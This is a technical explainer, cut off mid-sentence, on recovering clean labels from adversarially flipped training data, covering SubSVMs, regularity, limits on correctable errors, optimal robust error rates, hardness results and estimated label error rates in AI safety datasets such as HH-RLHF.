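# Recovering clean training labels from adversarially corrupted data

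## The problem: training labels changed by an adversary

Programs that sort things into categories usually learn from labelled examples, and often some of the labels are wrong. Label recovery is the task of working out a dataset's original labels after somebody has changed some of them. Laxman, Mittal and Venkatesan (2013) introduced the problem as "error correction in learning" in *Error Correction in Learning using SVMs*.

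Suppose a training set contains ten emails. Each email has one feature, the number of links it contains, and a label, "ok" or "spam". An adversary has flipped two of the labels.

| Links | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dataset | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | ok | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| Observed dataset | ok | ok | spam | ok | ok | ok | spam | spam | ok | spam |

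The learner sees only the observed dataset and knows that at most two of its ten labels are wrong. The clean dataset could therefore be any of 56 candidates, one for each way to change zero, one or two labels, and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them based on the labels alone. If the learner also knows that the clean labels follow a cut-off, with "ok" below some number of links and "spam" above it, only one candidate fits. It differs from the observed dataset in the labels of the emails with 2 and 12 links, so those two labels are the wrong ones.

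The cut-off is a classifier, a rule that takes the description of an example and returns a label. A program works out the rule from labelled examples, which are called its training set. If each email were described by two numbers instead of one, the boundary between the classes could be a straight line, and with hundreds of numbers it could be a flat surface that generalises a line. The cut-off, the line and the flat surface are all linear separators, and a dataset is linearly separable if a linear separator can put every example on its correct side. The margin (γ) is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. In the clean dataset above, a cut-off at 7.5 links has a margin of 2.5, which is larger than that of any other cut-off. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier whose training procedure looks for the separator with the largest margin. When no separator fits every example,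 the usual version allows some violations but penalises them.

The corruption fraction (ν) is the share of all labels that are wrong, here 2 in 10. The minority share (β) is the smaller class's share of the clean dataset, here 4 in 10. The error parameter (ρ) is the number of wrong labels divided by the size of the smaller class, here 2 in 4, so ν = ρβ. Laxman and colleagues let the adversary flip up to ρβℓ labels in a dataset of ℓ examples. They require ρ to be below 1, because otherwise the adversary could relabel the whole smaller class. The learner doesn't know ρ or β, only an upper limit on their product.

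### Chance, bias and malice

Much of the theory of wrong labels assumes that the errors are random. In the simplest model, each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. Experimenters can easily create this kind of noise. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, takes pairs of responses in which one is marked as better and, with a fixed probability of up to 30%, marks the other one instead.

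Random noise does surprisingly little to the comparison between classifiers. A classifier with true error rate e disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, or the classifier is right and the label has flipped. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

With η = 0.2, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of examples disagrees with 20.6% of the noisy labels, and one that is wrong on 10% disagrees with 26%. Because the better classifier still disagrees with fewer noisy labels, a learner with enough data can succeed just by choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

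Human labeling errors are rarely this uniform. A hurried moderator might miss 20% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The standard description of such class-dependent noise is a transition matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, use such a matrix to score the quality of a whole dataset. Error rates can also vary between examples of the same class. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that preference data typically has this kind of noise, because raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

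An adversary doesn't have to flip labels according to any probabilities. Laxman and colleagues limit only the number of flips, so the adversary can study the whole dataset and choose the flips that do the most damage. In the email example, suppose the adversary had relabelled the emails with 4 and 5 links as spam. This is still only two flips, but the observed dataset now shows no sign of corruption, since a cut-off between 3 and 4 links fits all ten labels. Five different cut-offs are within two flips of the observed labels, and no method can determine which is the true one.

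In a dataset of ten examples, random errors could make most of the labels in a region wrong, but in a large dataset this is practically impossible. If 5% of 10,000 labels are flipped at random, roughly 5% are wrong in every sizeable region, so the majority in each region is still right. An adversary who can also flip 500 labels can flip every label in a region of 500 examples.

The damage comes from the adversary's choice of targets. Diochnos considers an intermediate case in which a coin toss decides which labels the adversary may flip, and the adversary then decides whether to flip each one. As long as some available classifier fits the clean data perfectly, learning from such data takes no more examples than learning under random noise. This makes sense because any label the adversary declines to flip stays correct. Diochnos reserves "poisoning" for an adversary who has a fixed budget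 and picks the targets, and gives an example in which a fairly modest budget makes the fewest-disagreements rule return a catastrophically bad classifier. In these terms, label recovery deals with poisoning that changes only labels.

There is also a computational obstacle. Guruswami and Raghavendra showed in 2006 that even when a linear separator fits the data almost perfectly, finding one that does better than guessing is intractable in the worst case. Laxman and colleagues conclude from this result that some assumption about the clean data is essential.

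An adversary who can rewrite the examples as well as the labels is even stronger. Diochnos reproduces a limit that Kearns and Li proved. If such an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε for every possible distribution of data. For a target of 5% error, that share is about 4.8%. The proof uses a kind of example that makes up a share ε of the data and on which two candidate rules disagree. The adversary inserts wrongly labelled copies of it until both labels are equally common, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. When the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, algorithms can tolerate a corruption rate arbitrarily close to one half.

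### Restoring labels, predicting well, removing bad examples

People who work on wrong labels have different goals. Relabelling replaces the observed labels with a best guess at the clean ones, and exact recovery is relabelling that restores every clean label. If the goal is only a classifier that predicts well on new examples, the wrong labels can stay, provided that training copes with them. Filtering the data requires finding the bad examples but not knowing their right labels.

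Exact recovery would satisfy all of these people, since a learner with the clean labels can train on them as usual and can list every label that changed. Good prediction is a much weaker achievement, as an experiment by Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, shows. They searched HH-RLHF, a collection by the AI company Anthropic of about 160,000 pairs of conversations in which people chose the better one. A language model acting as judge confirmed 3,873 flawed records among the pairs that their method had flagged. They then trained the same model from scratch on several versions of the data and measured how often it agreed with the original test labels:

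- With the data untouched, it agreed on 68.45% of test pairs.
- With the confirmed errors deleted, it agreed on 68.76%.
- With every flagged pair deleted and no judge involved, it agreed on 68.79%.
- With reversed choices flipped back, and pairs deleted only if both records were faulty, it agreed on 68.96%.

The gap between the untouched and the repaired data is half a percentage point, which is too small to rank the treatments with essentially one full run per version. But it shows that a model can predict almost as well with thousands of apparent errors in its training data as without them. Filtering also has a drawback, since deletion without a judge discarded 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 in which the judge had found nothing wrong.

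Cleaning labels before training can still achieve what better training methods cannot. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) study learners who collect several noisy labels for each example and combine them, for instance by majority vote. In one case, the learner ranks three or more items from pairwise comparisons. They prove that no convex loss function (the kind that training can minimise reliably) guarantees the right ranking if the learner uses the comparisons one at a time. A squared loss is enough if the learner pools the comparisons and each example has at least as many of them as there are items. However, their labels are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A learner facing an adversary has only one label per example and has to check it against the other examples.

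### Regularity: redundancy in the data

Error-correcting codes add redundant information so that the receiver can correct errors. To protect one bit, a sender can transmit it three times. If one copy flips and 010 arrives, the receiver knows that a valid message has three equal bits and decodes it as 000. This works because the parts of a valid message constrain one another. If all eight three-bit strings were valid messages, the receiver couldn't detect the error in 010.

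Laxman and colleagues compare the redundancy of a code with the regularity of a dataset, by which they mean that a few of its labels are enough to predict nearly all the rest. Under a cut-off rule, the clean labels of the emails with 3 and 5 links determine the label of the email with 4. If the clean labels had come from coin tosses, no label would help predict any other, and a flipped label could not be detected. The comparison is limited because an engineer chooses a code knowing how many errors it can correct, while the learner has to assume that a collection of emails has redundancy nobody designed.

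Let D be the clean dataset, and let D* be any probability distribution over its examples, such as the uniform distribution. Suppose we train an SVM on at least r examples drawn independently from D*, with their clean labels. For δ and θ below 0.5, D is r-regular at (δ, θ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the SVM's expected error rate on further examples from D* is at most θ. The same definition could use any other training method in place of the SVM.

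Suppose, for example, that a dataset of 10,000 examples is 85-regular at (0.05, 0.02). Then at least 95% of random samples of 85 clean examples yield a classifier that is wrong on at most 2% of the dataset, or 200 examples. This example uses r = 85 because Laxman and colleagues are interested in values of r that grow only like the logarithm of ℓ or the square of that logarithm, and the square of the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 85.

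Small values matter because the learner has to sample from the observed dataset. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 85 has no wrong labels only about 1.3% of the time, while a sample of 10 has none about 60% of the time. The learner cannot simply test for regularity either, because the test would need clean samples.

Linearly separable data always has some regularity. For an SVM trained on r clean examples from such a dataset, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ

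error ≤ (c/r) · [ (R²/γ²) · log² r + log(1/δ) ],

where R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains the data and c is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as r grows, so for any δ and θ some r is large enough, and a wide margin relative to the spread of the data keeps that r small. This is weaker than it sounds. Nothing in the argument stops r from exceeding the size of the dataset, and without a value for c nobody can calculate r. On the other hand, regularity does not require separability. A dataset on which the best line gets 1% of the examples wrong could still meet the definition with θ = 0.02.

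### Measured error rates in safety datasets

Developers use labelled conversations and comments to train language models to be harmless, and many of the labels look wrong. Zhu and colleagues ran a detection algorithm over 11 such datasets, seven of them different labellings of one collection of online comments, and estimated that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong. The rates ranged from 2.2% for obscenity labels to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness conversations. In one conversation labelled "unsafe", a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books and the assistant answers that there is no legal way to do it. People did not check all of the detections, and the estimate depends on the algorithm's assumption of redundancy, which is that texts with similar representations share a true label.

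Estimates from 2026 are often higher, and they differ. Pan and colleagues applied Cleanlab, an automatic tool for finding label errors, to five preference and rating datasets. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had human auditors review labels that didn't match the output of their automated safety judge, and changed a label only when three auditors agreed.

| Dataset | Source of the estimate | Labels in doubt |
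|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Zhu and colleagues, detection algorithm | 15.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 1,490 random training pairs | Song and colleagues, language model as judge | 14.9% |
| HH-RLHF | Pan and colleagues, Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zhu and colleagues, detection algorithm | 4.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Pan and colleagues, Cleanlab | 1.4% |
| BeaverTails | Zhu and colleagues, detection algorithm | 7.0% |
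| BeaverTails, sample | Suleymanov and colleagues, three human auditors | 14.7% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Suleymanov and colleagues say that many of their changes reflect a different safety policy rather than mistakes by the original raters. When Song and colleagues had models from three companies judge the same test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected new human labels for 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and the new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts. They had picked prompts on which a group of classifiers was unsure, so the 28% mismatch is not an estimate for the whole dataset. Their own annotators also agreed only moderately. The theory assumes that a clean dataset exists, which is doubtful for borderline prompts.

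All of these studies looked for mistakes, not attacks. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible placement of wrong labels also covers accidental ones, and Laxman and colleagues intend their model for both attacks and mistakes. But the guarantee requires the learner to supply an upper limit on ν, and available estimates for HH-RLHF range from 15% to 39%.

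## How many wrong labels could any method correct?

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner can correct only a limited number of flipped labels, because flips can turn two different clean datasets into the same observed one. The limit depends on what the learner assumes about the clean data. A labelling of the examples is admissible if it fits this assumption, and the distance between two labellings is the number of examples on which they differ.

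Suppose two admissible labellings differ on m examples, where m is even. If the first is the clean one, the adversary can flip half of those m labels, and if the second is the clean one, the adversary can flip the other half. The observed dataset is the same in both cases, so no method can tell which labelling is clean. Exact recovery from any k flips is therefore possible only if k is less than half the smallest number of examples on which two admissible labellings differ.

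This condition is also sufficient. Suppose the learner picks any admissible labelling within k flips of the observed one. The clean labelling is also within k flips of the observed one, so by the triangle inequality

distance(chosen, clean) ≤ distance(chosen, observed) + distance(observed, clean) ≤ 2k.

If 2k is smaller than the smallest distance between admissible labellings, the chosen labelling must be the clean one. For the same reason, a receiver who gets three copies of a bit can correct one flip but not two.

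In the email example, moving the cut-off past one email changes one label, so the smallest distance is 1 and a single flip can prevent exact recovery. If the learner also knows that the cut-off is at least 2 links away from every email, only three labellings remain: the true one, all "ok" and all "spam". The closest two differ on the four spam emails, so the learner can correct any single flip.

When k is too large for exact recovery, the triangle inequality still ensures that the chosen labelling has at most 2k errors. Relabelling could therefore double the number of errors, for example from 500 to 1,000 in a dataset of 10,000 labels. If two admissible labellings differ in exactly 2k places, no method can guarantee fewer than k errors. The adversary can put the observed labels halfway between the two, and the distances from any returned labelling to these two add up to at least 2k, so at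 least one distance is k or more. In that case, leaving the observed labels alone gives the best possible guarantee, although a method may do much better when the wrong labels are less cleverly placed.

### Three groups on a line

Data can be easy to learn from even when its wrong labels are impossible to correct. Suppose 100 points lie on a line in three tight groups, with group A near 0, group B near 1 and group C near 2.

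| | A (24 points) | B (26 points) | C (50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible clean dataset | negative | negative | positive |
| Another possible clean dataset | negative | positive | positive |
| Observed dataset | negative | 13 negative, 13 positive | positive |

Exactly 13 of the observed labels are wrong if either of the two clean datasets is the true one. The two clean datasets differ on 26 points, so any relabelling has at least 13 errors relative to one of them. If the groups were personal messages, newsletters and advertisements, the learner would have to decide whether newsletters count as spam, with half of them labelled spam and half not.

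Both clean datasets are ordinary. A cut-off at 1.5 separates the classes in one and a cut-off at 0.5 separates them in the other, both with a margin of nearly 0.5. An SVM can also learn either dataset from about ten clean examples. If B is negative, the SVM classifies all 100 points correctly whenever its sample includes points from both B and C, which happens about 95% of the time. If B is positive, it needs points from both A and B, which happens about 89% of the time. Both datasets are therefore 10-regular at (0.12, 0.01) under uniform sampling.

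The corruption fraction in this example is 0.13, so no tolerance near one half can hold for all separable data. Laxman and colleagues state a tolerance of roughly one half, less some correction terms, for their algorithm SubSVMs, so those terms cannot be small for every separable dataset. Their limit on the adversary allows this example. The error parameter ρ is 13/50 = 0.26 if B is negative and 13/24, or about 0.54, if B is positive.

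A smaller middle group makes exact recovery even harder. If B has two points and the other groups have 49 each, one flip splits B evenly. Ten random clean examples include points from both A and C more than 99% of the time, and the resulting SVM is then wrong on at most the two points in B. So both clean datasets are 10-regular at (0.01, 0.02), but one wrong label in 100 prevents exact recovery. Regularity at θ = 0.02 allows a classifier to be wrong on 2% of the data, and the two labellings may differ on exactly those points.

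A learner who knew that the classes were equally large could tell that B was negative in the original example, because only that labelling puts 50 points in each class. But the learner in Laxman and colleagues' model doesn't know β.

### Why one half is a ceiling

Many assumptions treat the two classes alike. For example, if a linear separator fits a dataset, the same boundary with its sides swapped fits the dataset with every label reversed, with the same margin. An SVM trained on the reversed labels also makes the same number of mistakes as one trained on the originals. If an assumption allows both a labelling and its exact opposite, an adversary with ℓ/2 flips can make them indistinguishable, because the two differ on all ℓ examples.

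A learner can reach this ceiling if the only two candidates are a labelling and its opposite. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, the right candidate is the one that agrees with most of the observed labels. Adding any other candidate lowers the number of flips the learner can correct, because the new candidate is closer to one of these two than they are to each other.

Laxman and colleagues' adversary always corrupts less than half of the labels, because ρ < 1 implies that ν < β ≤ 1/2. If more than half are wrong, a learner needs information that distinguishes a labelling from its opposite, such as a few trusted labels.

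### The best error rate on new examples

A learner who wants to predict well doesn't need to restore the dataset. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how low the error rate on new examples can be. In Blanc's model, the learner knows a class of rules that contains the true one, and the examples come from an unknown distribution. The adversary sees the whole clean sample and then flips about a share ν of its labels, with some random variation in the exact share.

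With a fixed classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same example, the best error rate a learner can guarantee is 2ν. If the classifier may randomize its answers, the best rate is ν. With enough data, a learner can get as close to these rates as desired.

Blanc credits the lower limit for fixed classifiers to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. Their argument uses one example that occurs many times. Suppose copies of one chain letter make up 10% of all email, and two candidate rules differ only on whether it is spam. With ν = 0.05, the adversary can flip the labels on half of the copies, so that the labels look the same whichever rule is true. A fixed classifier must give every copy the same answer, so under one of the two rules it is wrong on 10% of all email. A classifier that tosses a coin for each copy is wrong on 5% under either rule.

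A fixed classifier can keep its error on the sample to at most 2ν. The true rule disagrees with a share ν of the observed labels, so the rule with the fewest disagreements disagrees with at most ν of them. By the triangle inequality, the two rules differ on at most 2ν of the sample.

To achieve error ν, Blanc looks for a predictor that disagrees with each rule in the class at most slightly more often (by ε) than the observed labels do. The true rule disagrees with only a share ν of the observed labels, so the predictor's error is at most about ν, even though the learner doesn't know which rule is true.

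Such a predictor exists because, for any weighted mixture of rules, the answer with the most weight on each example contradicts only the lighter side of the mixture. The observed label contradicts either the lighter or the heavier side, so a predictor that always gives the heavier answer disagrees with the rules, averaged over the mixture, no more than the observed labels do. By the minimax theorem of game theory, some randomized predictor then meets the condition for every rule at once. Blanc's algorithm finds one by starting with a single rule, then repeatedly looking for the rule on which the current predictor does worst and adding some of it to the mixture. This takes on the order of 1/ε² steps.

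This achieves nothing new for relabelling a given dataset, because the observed labels trivially meet the same condition and already have error ν. The algorithm adds the ability to label new examples, which have no observed labels, with the same error rate.

The gap between 2ν and ν for fixed classifiers also depends on recurring examples. If no example has a probability above p, Blanc shows how to replace the coin tosses with a fixed answer for each example. With probability at least 1 − δ, this adds at most a constant times √(p · log(1/δ)) to the error. If every email is practically unique, the added error is tiny because the lucky and unlucky choices nearly cancel out over so many emails.

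However, the resulting classifier may not belong to the class of rules that the learner started with. In Blanc's example, applied here to 20 equally common categories, each admissible rule marks exactly one category as positive. An adversary with ν = 0.05 can flip all the labels in the positive category, so that every observed label is negative. The learner then cannot tell which category was positive. Restricting it to admissible rules can increase its error, since even choosing one at random gives an error rate of 9.5% in the worst case, while always answering "negative" is wrong on only 5%.

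Diochnos describes a case with no recurring examples in which the rule with the fewest disagreements has an error rate almost the full factor of two above the adversary's budget. The examples are long strings of zeros and ones, and the true label depends only on the number of ones. The adversary picks counts of ones that together cover slightly more than 10% of all strings and flips just over half the labels at each count, which takes a budget slightly above 5%. Most labels at each chosen count are now wrong, so the rule with the fewest disagreements is wrong on all of these strings.

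Blanc also found the optimal rates for adversaries who can replace whole examples. In the table, ν is the share of examples or labels that the adversary corrupts.

| What the adversary can do | Fixed classifier | Randomized classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flip labels of its choice | 2ν | ν |
| Replace examples of its choice | 2ν | 1.5ν, or ν if the learner knows how unlabelled examples are distributed |
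| Replace randomly selected examples | ν/(1 − ν) | half of ν/(1 − ν) |

The bottom row shows that Kearns and Li's limit depends on whether the classifier is randomized. An adversary who controls about 4.8% of the examples can force an error of 5% on a fixed classifier, but only 2.5% on the best randomized one.

All these rates measure error against the clean labels. Some theorems instead measure error against the corrupted labels, and Blanc points out that the rule that disagrees with the fewest corrupted labels already achieves about ν by that measure. Such a theorem does not show that the error remaining after correction, measured against the original labels, is at most ν.

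### When the obstacle is computation

Blanc's algorithm assumes a subroutine that finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. This is easy on a line, where the learner can try every cut-off. It can be intractable for linear separators in many dimensions, even when few labels are wrong.

When no labels are wrong, fast methods can find a separator with as small an error as desired. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, notes that the same holds when the best separator misclassifies a fraction of the data on the order of (log M)/M, where M is the number of dimensions. That fraction shrinks towards zero as M grows, so the result doesn't cover a fixed corruption fraction such as 1%.

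*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) strengthened Guruswami and Raghavendra's result for fixed fractions. It considers rules that require several yes/no conditions to hold together, such as "contains a link and comes from an unknown sender". Every such rule is also a linear separator. Even if one of these rules fits 99% of the examples, finding a linear separator that is right on 51% is NP-hard. The same holds with any fixed percentage below 100% in place of 99%, and any fixed percentage above 50% in place of 51%. Researchers before Guruswami and Raghavendra had ruled out much less. Amaldi and Kann, for example, showed only that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 261/262 of the best achievable number of correct answers.

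Calling this problem NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The P versus NP question is whether such algorithms exist, and it was still open in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026).

Feldman and colleagues' theorem applies only to methods that return a linear separator. A vote among several separators is generally not a linear separator, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, pointed out that nobody had proved NP-hardness for methods that can return any classifier. The paper instead based its hardness result for these methods on an assumption about random logical formulas.

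Tiegel reached a similar conclusion by assuming, as cryptographers do, that lattice problems such as finding a nearly shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid are hard. If the assumption holds, no efficient method of any kind can do noticeably better than guessing on every dataset, even when the best linear separator mislabels a share of examples that approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows.

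Assumptions about the examples make the task easier, but only to a limited extent. For data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a known algorithm comes within ε of the best separator's error in time M raised to a power of order 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Tiegel showed that, under the lattice assumption, no algorithm can be much faster. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives another hardness result for Gaussian data, limited to separators that pass through the origin.

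Not every dataset with wrong labels is hard. Diochnos stresses that learning can still be possible even though finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard. Under random noise, for instance, a learner can find a good rule of the "all these conditions hold" type by using statistics to discard irrelevant conditions, without minimising disagreements.

Regularity with a small r also avoids the computational obstacle. Suppose a dataset is 10-regular at (0.05, 0.02) under uniform sampling and 5% of its labels are wrong. A random sample of ten has no wrong labels about 60% of the time. At most 5% of samples are unrepresentative, so more than half of all samples have no wrong labels and yield an SVM that errs on at most 2% of the dataset. If the learner trains SVMs on 20 samples, at least one of them is almost certain to be this accurate, and it disagrees with at most 7% of the observed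 labels. The learner can quickly find the SVM with the fewest disagreements. Even if this is a different SVM, it also disagrees with at most 7% of the observed labels, so it is wrong on at most 12% of the clean ones.

This is fast, but it only guarantees an error of at most 12%, and the observed labels already have an error of 5%. To guarantee an improvement, a method needs a stronger assumption about the clean data or about where the wrong labels are.

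## Voting among classifiers trained on small samples: the SubSVMs guarantee

SubSVMs, the algorithm that Laxman and colleagues propose, trains many SVMs on small random samples of the observed dataset and relabels every example by majority vote. If most of the SVMs are roughly right and their mistakes fall on different examples, the vote is better than any one of them. The algorithm works as follows:

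1. Toss a fair coin to choose one of the two classes as they appear in the observed dataset, and pick a random example from that class. Do this s times.
2. Train an SVM on these s examples with their observed labels.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are J SVMs.
4. Give each of the ℓ examples the label that most of the J SVMs predict for it.

"SubSVMs" is short for "subsample bagging of SVMs". Bagging, which Breiman introduced in *Bagging Predictors* (1996), means training classifiers on random samples of one dataset and letting them vote. In ordinary bagging each sample is as large as the dataset, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, every sample has close to 5% wrong labels. Laxman and colleagues suggest setting the sample size s to log ℓ or log² ℓ, which is about 9 or 85 for a dataset of 10,000 examples. The share of wrong labels varies far more among samples of ten, most of which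 have none while a few have two or three.

### Why separable data is regular

The guarantee for SubSVMs assumes that the clean dataset is linearly separable with margin γ and r-regular at (δ, θ). Separability alone ensures regularity at some r, because the standard error bound for SVMs shrinks as r grows. The bound applies with the same γ to every clean sample, because a separator with margin γ on the whole dataset has at least that margin on any sample from it. The SVM finds the separator with the widest margin on the sample, so that margin is also at least γ.

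Later work gives a better idea of how large r must be. An SVM's boundary depends only on certain examples close to it, and deleting any other example leaves the boundary where it was. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, used this stability to remove the logarithmic factor from the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of an SVM trained on r clean examples is at most a constant times

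(R²/γ² + log(1/δ)) / r,

and no bound of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor. The margin isn't the only route to regularity either. According to *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), an SVM in M dimensions needs on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/θ clean examples, however narrow the margin. Separable data with few features is therefore regular at a moderate r even if the two classes almost touch.

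### What class balancing does

The coin toss in the first step protects the smaller class. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 emails are spam and the adversary flips 375 labels, so ρ = 0.75 and ν = 3.75%. The adversary could relabel 375 spam emails as "ok" or 375 good emails as "spam". The table gives the average contents of a sample of 20.

| Attack and sampling | Spam, labelled "spam" | Spam, labelled "ok" | Good, labelled "ok" | Good, labelled "spam" |
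|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide spam, uniform | 0.25 | 0.75 | 19 | 0 |
| Hide spam, balanced | 10 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Invent spam, uniform | 1 | 0 | 18.25 | 0.75 |
| Invent spam, balanced | 5.7 | 0 | 10 | 4.3 |

With uniform sampling, an SVM is unlikely to learn what spam looks like. If the adversary labels spam as good, three quarters of the spam in the sample has the wrong label, and if the adversary labels good emails as spam, the sample has only one correctly labelled spam email on average. With balanced sampling, correct labels outnumber wrong ones among both the spam and the good emails under either attack.

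This holds for any ρ below 1. The adversary does the most damage to the observed smaller class by adding ρβℓ examples that don't belong there. That class then has βℓ correct labels and ρβℓ wrong ones, so a share 1/(1 + ρ) is correct. The adversary does the most damage to the larger class by moving ρβℓ examples of the smaller class into it, which leaves a share (1 − β)/(1 − β + ρβ) correct. That share is lowest when the classes are equally large, where it also equals 1/(1 + ρ). So more than half of the labels in each observed class are correct. In the example, the worst share is 1/1.75, or 57%.

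The proof of the guarantee requires each sample to contain at least r/2 correctly labelled examples of each class. With r = 6 and invented spam, a sample of 20 falls short about 5% of the time under balanced sampling and 92% of the time under uniform sampling. Laxman and colleagues prove that a fair coin minimises an upper bound on the worst-case probability of falling short, since a biased coin would make one class more likely to have too few correctly labelled examples. This result holds only if the sample size s is somewhat larger than 2r (at least 18 for r = 6 and at least 29 for r = 10). For smaller samples, a fair coin may even be the worst choice.

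Balancing can increase the share of wrong labels. When the adversary labels non-spam as spam, 21% of the labels in a balanced sample are wrong, compared with 3.75% in the dataset.

### Why clean samples are not enough

The simplest argument for voting is that most samples might contain no wrong labels. If so, most of the SVMs are the ones that the clean dataset would have produced. Under uniform sampling, a sample of size s is wholly clean with probability (1 − ν)^s, which is above one half only if

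ν < 1 − (1/2)^(1/s).

| Sample size s | Largest ν at which most samples are wholly clean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 85 | 0.8% |

These limits are far below one half. For the recommended sample size of log² ℓ, they are even below 1.4%, the lowest estimate of wrong labels in the safety datasets. Balanced sampling can make the problem worse by leaving fewer samples clean. With 375 invented spam emails, 68% of uniform samples of ten are clean, compared with only 9% of balanced samples.

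Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the clean-sample argument into a rigorous certificate, a proof that a given prediction stays the same under any set of changes up to a stated number. The changes can be to the examples as well as the labels. If the gap between the vote shares of the leading label and the runner-up is g, no adversary can change the outcome by modifying less than about a share

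1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)

of the training set. A unanimous vote has g = 1, and for samples of ten the formula again gives 6.7%. If the vote is split 80 to 20, the limit falls to 3.5%. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers on samples of 100. For 91.1% of the test images, the vote was correct and provably stayed the same under any changes to 100 training examples.

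A learner who holds an observed dataset can use such a certificate to conclude that the vote would have been the same on the clean data. The vote may still be wrong, because the SVMs could have been wrong on the clean data too.

Jia and colleagues also proved that their limit is the best possible for a vote among arbitrary classifiers. If the adversary can modify more examples than the limit allows, the outcome changes or ends in a tie for some training method with the same vote shares. Such a method may return the opposite answer whenever its sample contains even one bad example. A guarantee above 6.7% for samples of ten therefore has to rely on the training method withstanding some wrong labels within its own sample. Laxman and colleagues try to prove that SVMs do.

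### The proof

Let η be an upper bound on the probability that a balanced sample has fewer than r/2 correctly labelled examples of either class. The proof has six steps.

1. Take a sample that does have enough correct labels, and imagine training an SVM on only r of the correctly labelled examples. Its margin would be at least γ. The other s − r examples might lie on the wrong side of its boundary, but since all the data fit in a ball of radius R, each of them misses its place by at most 2R.

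2. The SVM that the algorithm really trains gets all s examples. It trades off the width of the margin against the sum of the squared distances by which examples miss it. The imagined SVM shows that a margin of γ is available with a sum of at most 4R²(s − r). A version of the error bound for data that isn't separable adds this sum to R². Except with probability δ, the trained SVM's error is therefore at most

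   ε = (c/s) · [ (R² + 4R²(s − r))/γ² · log² s + log(1/δ) ].

   This is the error on further balanced draws from the observed dataset, measured against the observed labels.

3. On uniform draws the error is at most 2ε, because all the mistakes might fall in a class that makes up half of the balanced draws and nearly all of the dataset.

4. Measured against the clean labels, the error is at most 2ε + ν, since clean and observed labels differ on a share ν of the examples.

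5. Counting every failure in the earlier steps as a completely wrong SVM, the average error of one SVM is at most

   φ = (1 − η − δ)(2ε + ν) + η + δ.

6. If φ is below 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent votes strays from its expected value, makes the probability of a wrong majority at most exp(−2J(1/2 − φ)²). With φ = 0.4 and 1,000 SVMs, that is about two in a billion.

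To state the result in terms of regularity, Laxman and colleagues replace the part of ε that doesn't involve s − r by θ. They conclude that SubSVMs recovers the clean dataset, given enough votes, if

ν < 1 − 2θ − 1/(2(1 − η − δ)) − 4cR²(s − r) log² s/(γ²s).

When η and δ are small, the terms without θ or c add up to about 1/2. When s is as small as the class-balancing result allows, s − r is more than half of s, and the last term grows like log² r. This gives the paper's summary of the tolerance as roughly 1/2 − 2θ − O(log² r).

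Two of these steps contain slips. Step 3 doubles all of ε, so the result correctly has 2θ, but the last term was not doubled. With balanced sampling, that term's factor should be 8, not 4.

Substituting θ for part of ε is a more serious mistake. Regularity limits the actual error of an SVM trained on clean data, whereas ε is the value of an upper bound on that error, which may be much higher. The dataset with three groups on a line is 10-regular at (0.12, 0.01), but for samples of ten the part of ε that θ replaces is about 2.3 if c = 1, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Defining θ as the value of the bound would repair the theorem, but then hardly any dataset would meet the assumption at a small r.

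### How large the last term is

A tolerance that contains "− O(log² r)" is odd, because log² r grows without limit while the tolerance starts at one half. Everything depends on the constant. With s = 20, the class-balancing result allows r to be at most 6, and log² 20 is about 9.0. With the corrected factor, the last term is

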